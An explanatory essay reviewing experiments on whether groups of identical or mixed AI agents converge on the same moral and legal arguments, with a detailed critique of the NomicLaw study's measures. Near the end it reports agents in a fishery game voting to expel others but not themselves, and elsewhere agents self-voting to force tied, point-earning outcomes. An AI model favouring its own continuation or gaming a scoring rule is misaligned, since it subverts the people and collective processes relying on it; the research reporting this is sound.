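# Do groups of identical AI agents converge on the same normative arguments, and does model diversity change that?

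## What is being asked and how it is measured

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. An *agent* is one running instance of a model that takes its own turns in a discussion. Developers often run several agents as a group, in which they read one another's messages, argue, and then settle on an answer by voting or another method. In a *same-model group* (usually called "homogeneous" in research papers) all the agents run on one model, and in a *mixed-model group* ("heterogeneous") they run on different models. When the question is moral or legal, the type of group may affect which reasons come up at all.

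Suppose five copies of one AI model have to draft a rule on who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. The first wants the manufacturer to pay, because it would be unfair to leave the injured person with the bill. The second proposes a compensation fund, also out of fairness. The third and fifth argue from fairness too, and the fourth cites existing traffic law, so the group gives two kinds of reason. Now suppose five different models draft the rule and give five kinds of reason. One argues from fairness, one cites the law, one wants to prevent the next crash, one wants a way to trace who is responsible when things go wrong, and one objects that pedestrians never agreed to the risk.

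Whether real groups differ like this is an empirical question. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives agents nearly this task, with a self-driving collision as one of its four cases. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a group of agents as a check. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) points out that several agents that have lost their independence look like several safeguards but provide only as much protection as one.

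### Why copies differ, and how far

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, and in the simplest experiments they also share the same instructions. Their answers still differ, partly by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. If one copy opens with "It would be unfair" and another with "The law already", the rest of each answer follows from its opening.

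At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely word, which removes most of this variation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one model a ten-item personality questionnaire twice at temperature zero. Copies that talked to no one between the two tests got exactly the same scores.

Position in the conversation also matters. The first speaker has only the question, while the fifth has four arguments to read and may repeat them, answer them or look for something new. Over a longer discussion, the copies come to have read different things. Zheng and colleagues split eight copies into two camps, gave each camp its own short briefing on a budget problem, and had the copies talk in pairs within their camp for thirty rounds. The copies then answered the personality questionnaire, which had nothing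 to do with budgets. Summed over five traits, their scores moved 0.92 points further than those of copies given the same briefings but no conversation, a modest shift of about 0.18 points per trait. Copies that spent the same number of turns writing alone moved about three quarters as far, so most of the effect seems to come from accumulating text of any kind. The additional effect of conversation was too small to distinguish from chance.

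Shared training limits the variety that random sampling can produce. A model can only produce arguments to which it already gives some probability, and it mostly produces those it gives a high probability. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, call this region of familiar, mutually reinforcing continuations the "modal basin". Asking the same model again, or asking it to check its own work, samples from nearly the same distribution, so the resulting agreement "may be a property of the basin, not of the world". They argue this from how the models work and do not measure it. They add that changing the model's role changes the distribution and can bring out arguments that the model would hardly ever produce unprompted. Experimenters routinely do this by giving an agent a *persona*, which is a character, role or viewpoint set in its instructions.

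An experiment by Fadel and colleagues gives some idea of how strong the pull is. They ran 25 copies of a small open model, gave each a persona (a job, a temperament and a starting opinion somewhere between strongly against and strongly for) and had them write about abortion, immigration, climate policy or the political direction of a country. In one condition, each agent saw only its own earlier text, so the agents could not persuade each other. Over ten rounds, the variance of opinion fell by 44% on average, with nearly all of the drop between the first and second rounds. Some of the drop may be an artefact of the prompts, because only the first-round prompt told agents to word their opinions as strongly as assigned. The rest looks like the model drifting back toward what it would have written without the persona.

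### Verdicts and arguments

A *verdict* is the answer, vote or rating that an agent gives. A *normative argument* is a reason the agent offers for what ought to be done, permitted or made law. To count arguments, researchers have a coder (a person or another model) put each one into a category, called a *theme*. Hota and Jokinen used ten themes: justice, legality, accountability, transparency, consent, harm, rights, utility, responsibility and solidarity. They counted "avoids unjust bias" as justice, "complies with regulation" as legality, and "reduces future risk" as harm.

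Agents can agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven models 500 short moral cases. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people who judged the case marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas all the models marked it as morally wrong because of the theft.

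The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89% of all cases, but overlap in reasons was far lower. For everyday wrongdoing, where annotators could name several principles, a person and a model shared on average 35% of the principles they named. Two people shared only 42%, so ordinary variation among people accounts for much of the gap. The 69% overlap among the three strongest models may be more surprising, since they come from three different companies.

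Conversely, two agents can vote opposite ways while making arguments that a coder gives the same theme. For example, both can argue from harm. One argues that the manufacturer should pay for every crash because that will force safer designs, while the other argues that its payments should be capped because driverless cars will save lives and should reach the road soon.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can largely agree on the qualities of two texts but weigh them differently when choosing the better one. It had 21 models compare pairs of written answers, first overall and then on 87 qualities such as clarity or level of detail. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 of the models split 8 to 11 on which was better. Yet all 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated the first more insightful. Over the full data, two models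 that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Qualities of a text are not moral reasons, and agreement was much lower on some important ones, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Still, a split or unanimous vote is poor evidence of how varied a group's reasons are.

Researchers who study citizen assemblies use "meta-consensus" to mean agreement on which considerations bear on a question and how, whatever each person concludes. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applied a measure of it to groups of five agents, who rated statements about a topic and ranked policies before and after talking. The measure compares how close two members are in their considerations with how close they are in their preferences. A group can therefore score high while its members still disagree about policy, and a unanimous vote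 doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Alike from the start, or alike after talking

A group's range of arguments can be narrow because of its membership or because of its discussion. A *composition effect* is a difference in variety that comes from the membership and exists before the discussion starts. An *interaction effect* is a change in variety that the agents cause by reading and answering one another. For example, suppose a mixed-model group starts and ends with five themes, and a group of identical agents would have started with two. The mixed-model group shows a composition effect but no interaction effect.

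An *echo chamber* is a group in which repetition of the group's own view strengthens that view or drives out the alternatives. Some philosophers reserve the term for groups that also teach their members to distrust outsiders, but agents in these experiments seldom have outsiders to distrust. Under the definition used here, the members must influence one another. If five copies answer the crash question in separate windows, they may all argue from fairness, but they don't form an echo chamber because no copy has seen another's answer. Flechtner describes the risk here as mistaking "convergence among the already-similar" for real integration of different views.

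In Flechtner's data, the average distance between members' survey answers started at about 18.8 in human assemblies and fell by 1.2 through discussion. It started at about 6.5 in single-model groups of agents and about 9.5 in mixed-model groups, and discussion left the agents very slightly further apart. The difference between 6.5 and 9.5 comes from group composition, but it is small compared with the difference between either figure and the human one. It is also limited as evidence about arguments, because Flechtner ran the models at temperature zero, which by itself makes copies more alike, and because the distance combines ratings of considerations with rankings of policies, so it mixes reasons with verdicts.

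Fadel and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Agents writing alone lost 44% of their variance, while the same agents in groups lost between 70 and 86%, depending on who could read whom. Of 108 group runs, 98 ended with less variety than the matching solo run. The groups also ended more extreme than they began, while the solo agents grew milder. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion finished on the same side. The verdicts fit the pattern of an echo chamber, but nobody counted the reasons. Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Fadel's agents were instructed to begin with opposed opinions, so they had a lot of variety to lose, and they talked for ten rounds while Flechtner's talked for two.

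A true interaction effect can have more than one cause. *Conformity* means changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. An agent that changes its vote because of a good argument has not conformed in this sense, but the two cases look the same in the record of votes.

### Counting themes

The simplest measure of variety is the number of different themes, but it gives a theme that came up once in a hundred arguments the same weight as one that came up sixty times. Ecologists met this problem with species and solved it with an effective number. Let p be the share of arguments that fall under each theme. Then

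H = −Σ p ln p, and the effective number of themes is exp(H).

H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty about which theme the next argument will use. Taking the exponential, exp(H), turns it into a count of themes. A group that uses four themes equally often scores exactly 4, and it scores lower if it favours one of them. H alone is harder to interpret, because going from eight equally common themes to sixteen raises it by only a third, while exp(H) doubles. exp(H) belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to common or rare categories. Jost and González-Oreja recommend it in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica* because it is the only one that weighs each species exactly by its share.

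In an invented example, model A argues from justice 70% of the time and from legality 30%. Its H is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, and exp(0.611) is 1.84. Model B argues from harm 60% of the time and from justice 40%, so its exp(H) is 1.96. In a group drawn evenly from the two models, each type of argument's share is the average of its shares in A and B.

| | Justice | Legality | Harm | H | Effective themes |
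|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.611 | 1.84 |
| Model B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.673 | 1.96 |
| Even mix | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.975 | 2.65 |

The mix of models reaches 2.65 before the agents exchange any messages. This effect comes entirely from the group's composition, but an experimenter who looked only at the finished transcripts could easily attribute it to debate.

Pooling arguments from many groups can hide how little variety each group has. If fifty groups contain only A and fifty contain only B, their pooled arguments are 55% justice, 15% legality and 30% harm, which also scores 2.65. That equals the score for a pool from mixed groups, even though each A-only discussion drew on 1.84 themes and each B-only discussion on 1.96. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, uses the term gamma-diversity for the variety of the whole pool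 and works out how it relates to the parts. Here the typical variety within a group, exp of the average H, is 1.90. A comparison therefore has to state whether it measures variety within groups or across them. Someone whose case goes before a single panel cares about the variety within it, while a regulator looking at a thousand panels from different suppliers may care more about the variety across them.

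Mixing models does not always increase diversity. If model C uses four themes equally and model D uses only one of those four, an even mix has an exp(H) of 2.93, compared with 4 for copies of C alone. The measure also depends only on the themes the coder recorded, so two quite different arguments about harm count as one theme, and a poor argument counts as much as a good one.

### What a clean test needs

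The groups being compared have to be the same size, because a larger group looks more varied even when the model is the same. If each agent independently gives one argument, and model A argues from justice 70% of the time, then five copies will all argue from justice in about 17% of groups (0.7 to the fifth power), and ten copies in under 3%. Hota and Jokinen's comparison of five copies with ten different models has this problem.

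The prompts, temperature, number of rounds and rule for who speaks when should also match, and every model in the mix should have a same-model group of its own. Otherwise the baseline may reflect one unusually dull model. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) came close to this design. It gave eight copies of one model and a mixed pool the same two-line prompt, ran each set-up 21 times, and added series with a shuffled speaking order and with agents working alone. On a scale where 1 means identical habits of conversation, the copies scored 0.85 and the mixed agents 0.56. But only one model served as the baseline, and the mixed pool included an eighth member chosen because it would fail, so the mixed groups could react to error notices that the copies never saw. The study also coded behaviour such as small talk and taking the lead, so its results reveal little about moral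 reasons.

Each agent should record its verdict and its reasons privately before it reads anything from the others. Fadel and colleagues went a step further and used one and the same set of first-round texts for every condition, including a solo run in which the agents carried on alone. With V for the effective number of themes, the two effects then come apart:

composition effect = V(mixed, before discussion) − V(same-model, before discussion)

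interaction effect = V(group, after discussion) − V(same agents alone, after as many rounds)

Without the solo run, a study that starts from personas will blame conversation for variety that the agents would have lost anyway.

A discussion counts as one observation, however many agents take part, because they all read the same transcript and a stray remark in round one can influence everyone. Zheng and colleagues estimate that treating their eight agents as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of up to 1.91. At that maximum, the eight agents provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. Results also vary between runs. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times with different random seeds, and all three runs ended in the same kind of final state in only 8 of 36 combinations. Three runs per condition are also too few for the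 exact test that Zheng and colleagues use, which counts how many ways of relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be split three and three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition there are 70 ways, so the p-value can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

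## Five copies or ten models drafting laws: the NomicLaw experiment

In 1982 the philosopher Peter Suber published Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules. Hota and Jokinen built NomicLaw on that idea and presented it at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. Their agents propose laws about AI, argue for them and vote, either in groups of five copies of one model or in a group of ten different models. Both kinds of group face the same cases, so their arguments can be compared fairly directly. Groups of copies appeal to fairness much more than the mixed group does, and this main finding is probably sound. The numbers give less support to the obvious explanation, that ten models bring more arguments. Much of the voting data reflects the size of the groups.

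### The game

The four cases cover the self-driving collision, patterns of discrimination, the scanning of people's social networks, and a symphony that an AI composed. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule for the case, gives its reasons, votes for one of the proposals (which can be its own) and explains the vote. The agents have no persona or assigned ideology. They can read all earlier proposals, reasons and votes, along with the running scores.

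A winning proposal earns its author 10 points. If the vote ends in a tie or without a decision, every agent gets 5. Hota and Jokinen intended this to steer agents toward rules that others would accept, but an agent with an average chance of winning does better in a deadlock. It can expect 1 point from a decisive vote in a group of ten, or 2 in a group of five, while a deadlock guarantees 5. An agent should want a decisive vote only if it expects to win more than half the time. The simplest way to reach deadlock is for every agent to vote for its own rule. Copies of Llama2 came close to this, voting for themselves 87% of the time, and each copy won only 6% of rounds on average. Since a round has at most one winner, the five copies can have produced a law in about 30% of their rounds.

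In the same-model condition, Hota and Jokinen ran five copies of each model once on each case, for a total of 40 games and 1,000 agent turns. In the mixed-model condition, they ran one group of all ten models six times on each case, for a total of 24 games and 1,200 turns. They did not run groups of five different models or of ten copies of the same model.

All ten models are open-weight. Three belong to Microsoft's Phi-4 family, two are generations of Google's Gemma, two are generations of Meta's Llama, and the others are Qwen3, Granite3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. The mixed group therefore includes several closely related models. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 (Llama2 dates from 2023), so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

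### Labelling the arguments

Two models, Llama3 and Gemma3, labelled three texts from each turn: the rule, the reasoning behind it and the justification of the vote. For each text, they picked one of the ten themes as dominant. An argument that the manufacturer should pay because this is fair and also because it prevents crashes therefore counts only once, under the theme picked as dominant. Labelling only the dominant theme hides some variety within single arguments, in both kinds of group.

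To check the labels, Hota and Jokinen compared them with human labels on a random tenth of the data, 220 turns. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from random labelling with the same theme frequencies. Correcting for chance matters when one theme dominates. If two coders each assign justice to 70% of texts at random, they will agree on justice for about 49% of texts.

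| Text | Human and Llama3 | Human and Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Vote justification | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The methods section sets a minimum of 0.7, which Gemma3 missed on the reasoning behind proposals. That text is the closest to a normative argument, so the labels are least reliable where they matter most. Still, people do not do much better on this kind of task. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, sorted constitutional clauses into 11 themes, and two human coders agreed on 64% of a sample of 100, a kappa of 0.60. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed only 51% and 53% of the time on the two hardest labels for a judge's legal philosophy, and models agreed with humans about as often.

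Llama3 and Gemma3 were also players, so they labelled transcripts that contained their own arguments. This is poor practice, but it is unlikely to have created the difference between the two conditions. Each model wrote a tenth of the text in both conditions, so a coder biased towards its own writing would have had the same amount of it to mislabel in each. A general tendency to label too many arguments as fairness would also affect both conditions, and would tend to hide a difference between them. Ricaud and Galushko avoided having models label their own arguments by using coders from a model family that took no part in their debates.

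### Copies rely more on fairness

The shares below are the approximate ranges that Hota and Jokinen give in their text.

| Theme | Mixed-model groups | Same-model groups |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 40–60% of proposals, reasoning and votes | often above 70% of proposals |
| Legality | 15–25% | 20–30% |
| Harm | 30–40% of reasoning in the collision case, under 10% in the discrimination case | rarely above 15% in any case |
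| Accountability | nearly 20% in the social-network case | under 10% in every case |
| Consent | 10–15% of the reasoning for proposals | almost absent |
| Solidarity | under 5% | almost absent |

Arguments from utility and transparency were rare in all groups. In mixed groups, utility reached 7% of proposals about the symphony and transparency reached 8% of votes, while groups of identical copies hardly used either.

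Hota and Jokinen do not calculate an effective number of themes, and the reported ranges are too wide to calculate it exactly. Invented shares that fit those ranges can give a sense of scale. A same-model pool with 70% justice, 20% legality and 10% harm has an effective number of 2.2. A mixed pool with 50% justice, 20% legality, 12% harm, 10% consent and 8% accountability has 3.9, nearly twice the variety in this example.

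Mixed groups discussed harm in a third or more of their reasoning when the case was a car crash, where physical danger is an obvious concern, and mostly dropped the subject when the case was about discrimination. Among copies, the share of harm stayed low throughout, and they seem to have made much the same argument in every case. For someone who consults a group of agents about a particular problem, this would be a more serious fault than using few themes, because those few could still be the right ones.

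According to the paper's text, consent nearly vanishes in same-model groups, but the caption of the figure for those groups lists it beside legality as a steady secondary theme. This contradiction makes the loss of consent less certain than the growth of justice.

The solidarity result is also odd. Hota and Jokinen used odds ratios to track which themes become more common between the rule and the reasoning for it. For solidarity in mixed groups the ratio is infinite, which they interpret as solidarity "always" turning up in the reasoning. An infinite ratio only means that the theme never appeared in a rule and appeared at least once in the reasoning. With a theme this rare, a handful of texts could produce it. A more reliable pattern, found in both conditions, is that legality is less common in the reasoning than in the rules (odds ratios of 0.31 in mixed groups and 0.14 among copies), while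 harm is more common (2.78 and 2.64).

### Votes and group size

Hota and Jokinen also report that copies vote for themselves more, trade votes more and change their votes less, which they take as a sign of insular groups. But a group of five and a group of ten would differ on most of these measures even if every agent voted at random.

| Measure | Ten models | Five copies | Random votes, group of ten | Random votes, group of five |
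|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for own proposal | 3–44%, mostly 15–33% | up to 87% | 10% | 20% |
| Votes returned to a supporter | 16% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Votes changed between rounds | 72% | 43% | 90% | 80% |
| Games won by the first proposer | 12% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Edge density | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Edge density is the share of all possible links between agents that the votes in a round create. NomicLaw describes the higher figure among copies as denser mutual endorsement. However, n agents with one vote each always create n of the n(n − 1) possible links, so the density is 1/(n − 1) regardless of whom they vote for. That gives 1/4 for the five copies and 1/9 for the ten models. The standard deviation of zero in both conditions suggests that the measure cannot vary.

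The advantage of speaking first also shrinks to almost nothing. If the first proposer won 25% of the 40 same-model games, that is ten games, where random choice would give eight. In the mixed groups, 12% of 24 games is about three, where random choice would give 2.4. (Ties lower the random figures somewhat in both.)

The evidence for self-voting is stronger. Copies of Llama2, Qwen3 and Gemma2 voted for themselves 87%, 74% and 55% of the time, far above the 20% expected by chance. But Llama3 also favored its own proposals in the mixed group, choosing them 44% of the time. That is 4.4 times the random rate, about the same multiple as for Llama2 among its copies. The points scheme also makes self-voting a sensible way to secure a tie. Among copies, self-voting may mean little, because if the five proposals are nearly the same, an agent that picks its own is not rejecting anyone's argument.

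The gap in vote changes is 29 percentage points, and random voting alone would produce 10 of them. Self-voting probably accounts for some of the rest, because an agent that always votes for itself never changes its vote. Self-voting may also inflate the figure for returned votes, because the definition doesn't exclude agents that "return" their own votes. The measures of self-voting, vote changes and returned votes may therefore all reflect the same habit. None of the three tracks an argument from round to round. Every agent writes a new proposal each round, so an agent that keeps voting for the same author may be supporting a different rule.

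The figures do not support two of the stronger claims. According to the discussion section, the stability of voting blocs "remained elevated" among copies, but the results give 0.53 for copies and 0.55 for mixed groups. The introduction describes alliances in mixed groups as about a quarter more variable, but agents switched blocs at rates of 39% and 36%. The claim that weaker models gain ground among their copies follows from how wins are counted. Gemma3 won 1% of rounds in the mixed group and 19% among copies of itself, but five copies share every win, so their average cannot exceed 20% or fall much below it unless rounds end undecided.

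Group size can also affect results for reasons other than arithmetic. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model debate Japanese legal questions that have known answers. With two to five copies of Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose modestly as the group grew. It fell as the number of rounds grew. An experiment that changes both the number of agents and the number of models cannot show which change caused a difference in the results. Hota and Jokinen overlook this when they state that only the models differ.

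### Do agents keep to their own arguments?

NomicLaw also reports how often an agent's vote had the same theme as its proposal. Averaged over the ten models, the themes matched in 33.0% of rounds in mixed groups and 39.8% among copies. Hota and Jokinen conclude that being grouped with different models prompts agents to reframe their arguments, while copies stick to theirs. However, the average difference is under seven percentage points, and three of the ten models matched more often in mixed groups. Llama3 had by far the largest difference of those three, with matches in 44.2% of rounds in the mixed group and 29.0% among copies. Among the other seven, Phi4-Mini-Reasoning had the largest difference, with a match rate almost 20 points higher among copies.

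The same table has a column for how often the theme changed between proposal and vote. By the stated definitions, a theme either matches or changes, so the two columns should add up to 100%, but for DeepSeek-R1 they add up to 120% in the mixed group and 59% among its copies. The paper nevertheless calls the contrast in the change column, 78–99% against 11–17%, "stark".

The column may hold counts. The mixed-group values are all whole numbers, which would fit a count out of the 120 rounds each model played. The same-model values are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit an average over five copies that each played 20 rounds. If so, themes changed in about 75% of mixed rounds and 73% of same-model rounds, and the contrast disappears. This is a guess, and even these figures are not fully consistent with the match rates. Either way, the column can't support any conclusion as printed.

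Copies seem to narrow their reasons more when they propose laws than when they judge one another's proposals. If justice made up 70% of both proposals and votes among copies, at least 40% of votes would have to match the voter's own proposal, and about 49% would match on justice by chance. The observed match rate was 39.8%. So either copies must have used a wider range of reasons when voting than when proposing, or justice reached 70% only in some of the cases.

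### The same ten models in different company

Given how Hota and Jokinen seem to have combined their data, a composition effect isn't enough to explain the theme results. Such an effect would arise because ten models have ten sets of habits, which gives a group of them more to draw on than five copies of one model.

NomicLaw gives one set of theme shares for all mixed games and one for all same-model games, with no breakdown by model. The same-model shares therefore appear to pool the games of all ten models. Each model wrote a tenth of the turns in both pools, 100 of 1,000 in one and 120 of 1,200 in the other. If every model argued the same way whether it played with copies of itself or with other models, the two pools would have the same shares, apart from sampling error, even if one model argued only from justice and another only from harm. Yet justice takes up 40–60% of one pool and often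 more than 70% of the proposals in the other.

Something in the games must have changed what the models wrote. Copies may have narrowed one another's arguments, because an agent that proposes a rule on grounds of fairness then reads four more fairness arguments in its own style and sees them win. Or the mixed groups may have widened the range, because when one model mentions harm, nine others can respond. Group size could also be responsible. Agents in a group of ten have twice as many proposals to read in each round, so a rare theme has twice as many chances to come up and attract an answer. Theme shares, unlike the number of themes, do not automatically grow with the group, but exposure to more proposals can change them.

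Some of the differences between same-model and mixed groups could be due to chance. Hota and Jokinen ran each model only once per case in the same-model condition and did no significance tests on it, reasoning that copies of a model merely duplicate one another. That is true within a game, but the 40 same-model games were separate runs and could have been tested against the 24 mixed games. All their tests concern which model wins in mixed groups, so they do not support the introduction's claim of statistically significant differences between the two kinds of group. Still, the gap on harm in the collision case is large. Harm was the subject of 30–40% of the roughly 300 pieces of reasoning from six mixed games, but apparently 15% or less of the roughly 250 from ten same-model games, one for each model. Ten different models would be unlikely to raise harm so rarely by chance.

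The first round can be used to test the pooled reading, because agents write their first proposals independently. If that reading is right, the first-round shares should be about equal in the two conditions and diverge later. For example, if half of the first proposals in both conditions rest on justice, justice would have to make up 75% of the copies' proposals in the remaining four rounds to average 70% over all five. If the shares already differ in the first round, the prompts or the labelling must differ in some way that Hota and Jokinen do not describe. They say they have released their logs, so others could make this comparison without running new games.

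The pooled shares also probably overstate the variety within a typical group of copies, because they reflect differences between the ten models.

The wider range of arguments in mixed groups may not carry over to the laws they pass. Of the 120 mixed rounds, 90 produced a winning rule. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama2 together wrote 37 of those rules, while Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama3 together wrote four. The models' win rates differ significantly (chi-square test, p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). The theme shares cover all proposals, whether they won or lost, so they don't show whether arguments from consent and accountability ever won a vote.

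Hota and Jokinen also acknowledge that they did not check whether the proposals differ in substance or only rephrase similar solutions. Ten agents could all propose a compensation fund, with one calling it fair, another calling it safe and a third citing the law. The theme count would then be high even though the agents had all proposed much the same law.

### Later experiments with legal questions

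Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between same-model and mixed-model groups in a legal setting, but later experiments cover parts of it. In the closest one, Ricaud and Galushko had groups of agents draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. A single model played every role in each assembly: five debaters with set outlooks (such as a Libertarian and a Communitarian), a neutral Secretary who wrote the text and, in half of the assemblies, an authoritarian opponent. Six models produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

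Some provisions appeared regardless of the model, including a ban on what the researchers call digital slavery, which is in all 40 constitutions. Beyond these shared provisions, which are partly due to the instructions, the models emphasized different topics. Clauses about freedom of thought and expression made up 50% of what Z-AI's model wrote and 12% of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote. DeepSeek and Gemini gave about 20% of their clauses to red lines and harm, against about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Differences this large should produce a composition effect in a mixed assembly. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that one model could cover another's blind spots, though this would take more computation, but they did not run such an assembly.

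To measure what debate among copies adds, the researchers had an outside model draft two constitutions for each assembly, one from the opening proposals alone and one from the later debate, and compared their themes. Non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9% of clauses and resource sharing from 1.0% to 2.7%, while freedom of thought fell from 20.5% to 18.4% and transparency from 14.3% to 11.5%. Two other themes shifted by 2 points each, so about 7% of clauses changed category in all. Because some rare themes gained and the most common one lost, the effective number of themes would rise by about 5% if the remaining five themes kept their shares.

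This counts against the idea that discussion among copies always narrows their range. It hardly refutes NomicLaw, though, because the setups differed in many other ways. The debaters had opposed personas, they first reacted to an anonymous pool of proposals without seeing one another's reactions, and no one earned points. Also, the 11 themes describe what a clause is about, so the count of themes would be the same whether a ban on shutting agents down without a hearing rested on harm, rights or fairness.

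The constitutions also give better evidence than NomicLaw that going first is an advantage. A digital-rights expert, whose file came first alphabetically, opened all 40 assemblies and supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a debater. Most of the others supplied around 15% each. The expert could also consult a set of legal documents, which may have helped, but Ricaud and Galushko attribute the difference to the speaking order.

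Laws in NomicLaw have no effect once they pass. Rehm (2026) noted this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* and built a setting where laws do have effects. Five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs and live under the ones they adopt, some of which expel a member. When the fish could not feed everyone, agents often drafted expulsion laws and then voted them down. In a controlled replay, one such law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come later. Qwen 3.5 122B backed its own bills 85% of the time when they turned out to expel another agent and 3% when they turned out to expel itself. If votes depend this much on whom a law affects, agents may also give different reasons for laws that bind them than for laws that bind no one.

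Two studies of models as judges show how much variety different models might add. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models decide whether an AI system's responses complied with 56 written rules. Most of the models tended to read the rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule, and for many rules at least one model often disagreed with the others about the same response. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared models and human examiners as graders of Thai bar-exam essays. Agreement was about 0.94 (1 is perfect) when a model graded the same essays again, and 0.77 among a panel of different models. The panel's grades still varied much less than the human examiners' grades, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for a typical essay, compared with 1.32. The models in these studies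 gave verdicts without discussion, but the results are consistent with the constitutional drafts. Different models differ more than copies do, but they may differ less than humans.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested that range with 26 models from six companies and 500 people. They asked for numbers in 25 situations where the law would require something reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and sampled each model twenty times per question. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the questions, usually because the models' answers clustered. Nearly all models answered 24 hours to the landlord question, for instance. But on the 22 questions for which Patel and colleagues list the median distance from the middle answer, the models were closer together than people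 on 13, equal on four and further apart on five. On how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the median distance was 60 days for models and 8 for people. A mixed panel might therefore disagree more than a human jury on some legal questions and barely at all on others.

Groups of copies don't always settle on a verdict, either. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had twelve agents running on one model play the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single dissenter gradually wins over the other eleven. Of 18 trials, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama-4-Scout, 17 ended without a unanimous verdict. In most trials the instructions gave eleven jurors an initial vote of guilty and one a vote of not guilty, and the GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per trial, so the hung juries were often almost unanimous, with a holdout. In all 18 trials the jurors cited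 the same handful of facts, such as the knife and the testimony of the woman across the street. The case file had only eight items and each persona came with a list of arguments to raise, so this overlap is weak evidence of what the models would have come up with by themselves. Still, the juries' failure to reach a verdict didn't reflect a wide range of reasons.

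## Policy panels with one model or several

NomicLaw changed the size of the group along with its models. An April 2026 experiment with a system called the AI Council avoided this problem by always using panels of seven voting members. On questions of public policy, panels with several models agreed less than panels of copies of one model, by roughly one vote in seven. But the measures of agreement depend only on which policies the agents preferred, so they give little information about the range of arguments. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), in which AI groups repeated a well-known human experiment on fair incomes, has the same limitation. It did find that the principle a group settles on depends on the model, and even on the language.

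### Seven evaluators with assigned values

In each run of the AI Council, three agents called champions debate a policy question, each arguing for one option. Seven evaluators then rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator has instructions to judge from a particular value perspective. Three have Security Focus, and the other four each have a different one of Performance Focus, Risk Tolerance, Pragmatism and Simplicity Preference.

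The experimenter wanted to reduce *artificial consensus*, in which evaluators converge on one option regardless of the values their instructions assign them. If the security-minded and risk-tolerant evaluators always vote alike, the seven-member panel provides little more than a single opinion.

The first scenario, based on research into Israeli child welfare policy, is about how to balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options are intensive support with small caseloads and frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. Intensive support has an obvious advantage because it gives families the most resources. The second scenario is about a city's housing crisis and has no obvious favourite among its options, which are strict rent control, looser zoning with incentives to build, and public housing paid for by new taxes.

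| Condition | Models | Coherence check | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mistral-7B for all ten agents | No | 25 |
| B | A different model for each evaluator, with the champions on their own assigned models | No | 35 |
| C | As in B | Yes | The same 35, rescored |

Condition C added no new discussions, so there were 120 in all. Condition B used seven small models that run on consumer hardware, including DeepSeek-R1-8B for Performance Focus, Mistral-NeMo for Risk Tolerance, Dolphin3-8B for Simplicity Preference and Mistral-7B for Pragmatism. All seven are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

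### How the experiment scores a vote

First-choice concentration (FCC) measures how far the votes pile up on one option. With N evaluators, K options and m votes for the most popular option,

FCC = (m − N/K) / (N − N/K).

An even split would score 0% and a unanimous vote scores 100%. The published formula rounds N/K down to a whole number, but the published list of possible scores (14.3%, 35.7%, 57.1%, 78.6% and 100%) fits only the unrounded version given here.

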